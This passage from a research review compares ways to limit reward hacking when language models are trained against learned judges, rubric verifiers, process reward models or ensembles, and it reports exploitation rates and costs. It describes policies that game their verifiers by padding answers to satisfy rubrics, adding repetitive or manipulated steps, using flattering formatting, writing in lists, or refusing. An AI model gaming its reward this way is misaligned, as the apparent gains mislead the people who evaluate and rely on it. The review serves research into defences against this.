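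| 8 billion, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Fell as the judge's score rose |
| 4 billion, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8 billion, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

The judges that led to high gold scores were all trained on the gold judge's own reasoning. Neither size nor agreement on the fixed test explains their success, since they included the smallest judge in the table but not the one with the best agreement. Liu and colleagues conclude that detailed supervision of a judge's reasoning can be critical. A less encouraging explanation is that the small judges also copied the gold judge's blind spots, so whatever fooled them fooled it too. The same training wasn't enough for a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, the smallest in the study, whose policies still lost gold reward late in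 training.

This experiment therefore doesn't show that reasoning makes a judge robust. It also weakens the evidence from other studies in which a model supplies the true reward, because a rising score from that model may mean only that it makes the same mistakes as the verifier. Answer keys and human experts are safer sources of the true reward. The experiment tested only general instructions. In mathematics, a rule requiring a final answer would at least block plain refusals.

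### Weak and strong verifiers of written criteria

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared a weak verifier with a strong one on open-ended medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as facts that a good answer should mention. The verifier decided which criteria a response met, and the reward was those criteria's share of the total weight. The weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the scientific ones. The strong verifier, gpt-oss-120b, which Liu and colleagues used as their gold judge, agreed with the panel on 92% of each.

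To measure hacking, the researchers compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart and looked only at criteria that the policy had newly satisfied according to its verifier. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these that the whole panel rejects:

$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

$w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$. $N_k$ is 1 if the verifier credits the criterion now but didn't at the previous checkpoint, and $J_k$ is 1 if all three panel models reject it. If the verifier newly credits criteria with a total weight of 20, and the panel unanimously rejects criteria that make up 8 of that weight, the rate is 40%.

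| Verifier used in training | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The main policy had 7 billion parameters. With the weak verifier, the medical rate also rose by about 25 points for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the weakness wasn't specific to a small policy.

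A rising rate can overstate the growth of hacking. Each checkpoint's responses are new samples, so some new credits are ordinary verifier errors. Suppose these errors add a weight of 5 at every checkpoint, while real improvement adds 10 early in training and 2 later. The rate then rises from 33% (5/15) to 71% (5/7), even though the policy hacks no more than before.

Results on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, are important supporting evidence. The policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at a score of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing 25% of its gain while its training reward was still rising. The policy trained with the strong verifier reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316.

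This favours the stronger verifier, but Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one policy for each combination of verifier and subject. The two verifiers also differ in more than capability, including their age, training and use of reasoning. The strong verifier's advantage might not have lasted in longer runs. The medical runs ended at about step 475, whereas the exploit that worked against the same model in Liu and colleagues' experiment rose sharply only after 700 steps or more. The runs differ in many other ways, and a refusal would satisfy few criteria in a medical rubric, but the comparison shows that a run can easily end before an exploit appears.

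The weak verifier gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but their errors were similar. Both often accepted a response that met only part of a criterion, inferred a claim that the response didn't make, or accepted a related topic in place of the required one. Some of the remaining exploitation may be legitimate disagreement. In a separate comparison, gpt-oss-120b matched medical experts' labels about as well as the panel's members did.

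A strong verifier also can't fix a bad rubric. The panel of models preferred the final medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b to the untrained policy on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric weight was for including something, so a policy could raise its score by adding material. HealthBench has a similar though smaller imbalance, so its scores may also overstate the improvement.

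The researchers also found a way to tell when to stop training without consulting a panel. They measured how much seeing the rubric raised the probability the policy assigned to its rubric-guided answers. This difference was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. The weak verifier's own reward did not indicate when that peak occurred.

### Using the verifier as a filter

How developers use a verifier can matter more than which one they choose. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced PROF, which uses a PRM to select the solutions the policy learns from, while an answer key still supplies the reward. PROF is meant to remove solutions that reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning. Claude flagged such reasoning in 26% of the correct answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

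PROF samples eight solutions to each problem and keeps four, split as evenly as possible between right and wrong answers. Among the right ones, it keeps those with the highest average PRM scores. It also discards right solutions with only one step or with 30 or more, which blocks the two kinds of step manipulation that Rahman and colleagues' policy learned. GRPO then computes advantages from the answer key alone.

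The researchers compared PROF with "blending", which adds the average PRM score to the answer reward. One version of PROF filters only the correct solutions and picks the incorrect ones at random, while the other filters both. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks after training with Zhang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM.

| Policy | Answer key only | Blended reward | PROF, right solutions filtered | PROF, both filtered |
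|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

Blending did worse than ignoring the PRM in all three cases. With the 7-billion-parameter policy, the blended reward led to ever longer solutions with repetitive steps, which raised the average step score.

The same policy was also trained with the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, which Tiwari and colleagues fooled with formatting and connecting words. Accuracy was 47.5% with blending and 51.0% or 50.5% with PROF. In this setting, how the score was used mattered more than how good the verifier was. Switching from blending to PROF's filtering gained at least three points with either PRM, while switching PRMs changed accuracy by about one point at most.

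Filtering is safer because a wrong solution can't earn a positive advantage, however high the PRM scores it. In the three-outcome model, the answer key scores the exploit below the correct answer, so Δ is negative. The PRM can still favour a style among the correct solutions, and its influence grows with the number of candidates. When the researchers kept four solutions from increasingly large samples, up to 16, accuracy eventually fell. When they filtered only the correct solutions, the decline began later, after samples of 12.

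The paper describes filtering out wrong solutions that the PRM scores highly, in case they contain sound steps, but this would also let wrong solutions that fool the PRM go unpenalized. The printed algorithm appears to do the reverse and keep these solutions, so it is unclear which rule the experiments followed.

PROF also seems to have improved the reasoning behind correct answers. Claude found flaws in 6% of the PROF policy's solutions with correct answers, compared with 8% after ordinary GRPO. The researchers also sampled eight new endings from each step of correct solutions by both policies. The endings from the PROF policy's steps reached the right answer more often, by 9% to 37% depending on the benchmark, although a right answer doesn't prove that the step before it was valid. However, PROF needs an answer key, so it can't replace a learned verifier for proofs or other work that has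 no answer key.

### Combining several reward models

Developers can also combine several verifiers, hoping they make different mistakes. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested groups of five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. Taking the lowest of the five scores, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, prevented any decline in the gold reward under best-of-N selection, with N up to 12,500. In reinforcement learning, these methods also needed a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed one 20 times larger, which reduced the policy's improvement.

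Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preferences instead of a gold model's labels. They pretrained five language models with different seeds and fine-tuned five reward models from each. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. When the ensembles with different pretraining chose among summaries, their choices beat the starting policy's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87% for the other ensembles and 85% for single reward models.

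Even the better ensembles had shared weaknesses. The policy for a general assistant learned to write about half of its answers as lists, although only 8% of the training responses were lists. Summaries doubled in length under one reward. Under another, they became shorter and left out their numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the members of an ensemble can make the same mistake far from the training data, so penalizing disagreement has no effect.

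Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the mathematics. If $J$ judges each have error variance $\sigma^2$ and their errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their mean error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

With four judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.56, the variance of their average error is 0.67σ², about the same as with 1.5 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind can't bring it below 0.56σ². In the paper's tests of real reward models, four judges also performed about as well as 1.5 independent ones. The paper also proves that the judges' scores alone can't reveal an error they all share, so finding it requires outside information about quality.

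In their test on GSM8K problems, averaging judges' scores helped slightly. When choosing among 32 solutions, five judges together picked a correct one 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores was clearly better than the plain mean. The model that wrote the solutions was right only 3% of the time, so the result may not apply to stronger policies.

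Later training runs had similar results. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* describes a run on GSM8K with four judges from different model families. The reward was smoother than with one judge, but after an initial improvement, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that when judges share a doubt, the trained model learns to refuse, and that using a panel of judges doesn't prevent this.

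### Costs and the missing comparison

The approaches differ greatly in cost.

| Approach | Main extra cost |
|---|---|
| Contrastive negatives | 10,000 to 20,000 examples and a round of fine-tuning |
| Adversarial training (Adv-RM) | About three times the computation of conventional training |
| Reasoning judge | As many GPUs as the policy in Liu and colleagues' runs |
| PROF | Twice as many sampled solutions, and a PRM score for each |
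| Ensemble of five | Five reward models to train and five scores for every response |

Contrastive negatives require extra compute only once, while larger judges, reasoning judges and ensembles require more for every response the policy writes. In Liu and colleagues' setup, training a reasoning judge took roughly 800 to 1,500 GPU-hours, and running it for 1,200 policy steps took about 3,800. PROF can offset some of its extra compute because the policy learns from fewer solutions. With similar total compute, it beat ordinary GRPO by almost two points.

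*UMM-RM* (2025) reviews ensembles that save compute by sharing most of one network or by averaging several reward models into one. But members that share a network also share its pretraining, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that differences in pretraining helped most.

None of these studies settles whether capability or training data matters more. Li, Wu and Liu held the judge's size fixed and changed its training, but used only one size of judge in reinforcement learning. Coste and colleagues varied the size of their reward models and the amount of training data, but not the kind. Liu and colleagues varied both size and training method, but none of their judges learned from counterfactual pairs or added negatives.

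The missing experiment would compare small and large verifiers, each trained with and without such examples, by running the same reinforcement learning against all four. It would need many seeds, because half of Li, Wu and Liu's runs on MATH with the original judge never collapsed. An answer key or human experts would have to provide the true reward, and the runs would have to be long enough for at least some of the stronger verifiers to fail. Measuring selection error beforehand, as Arunkumar and colleagues did, could show whether capability and training data both help by making the verifier rank responses more accurately.
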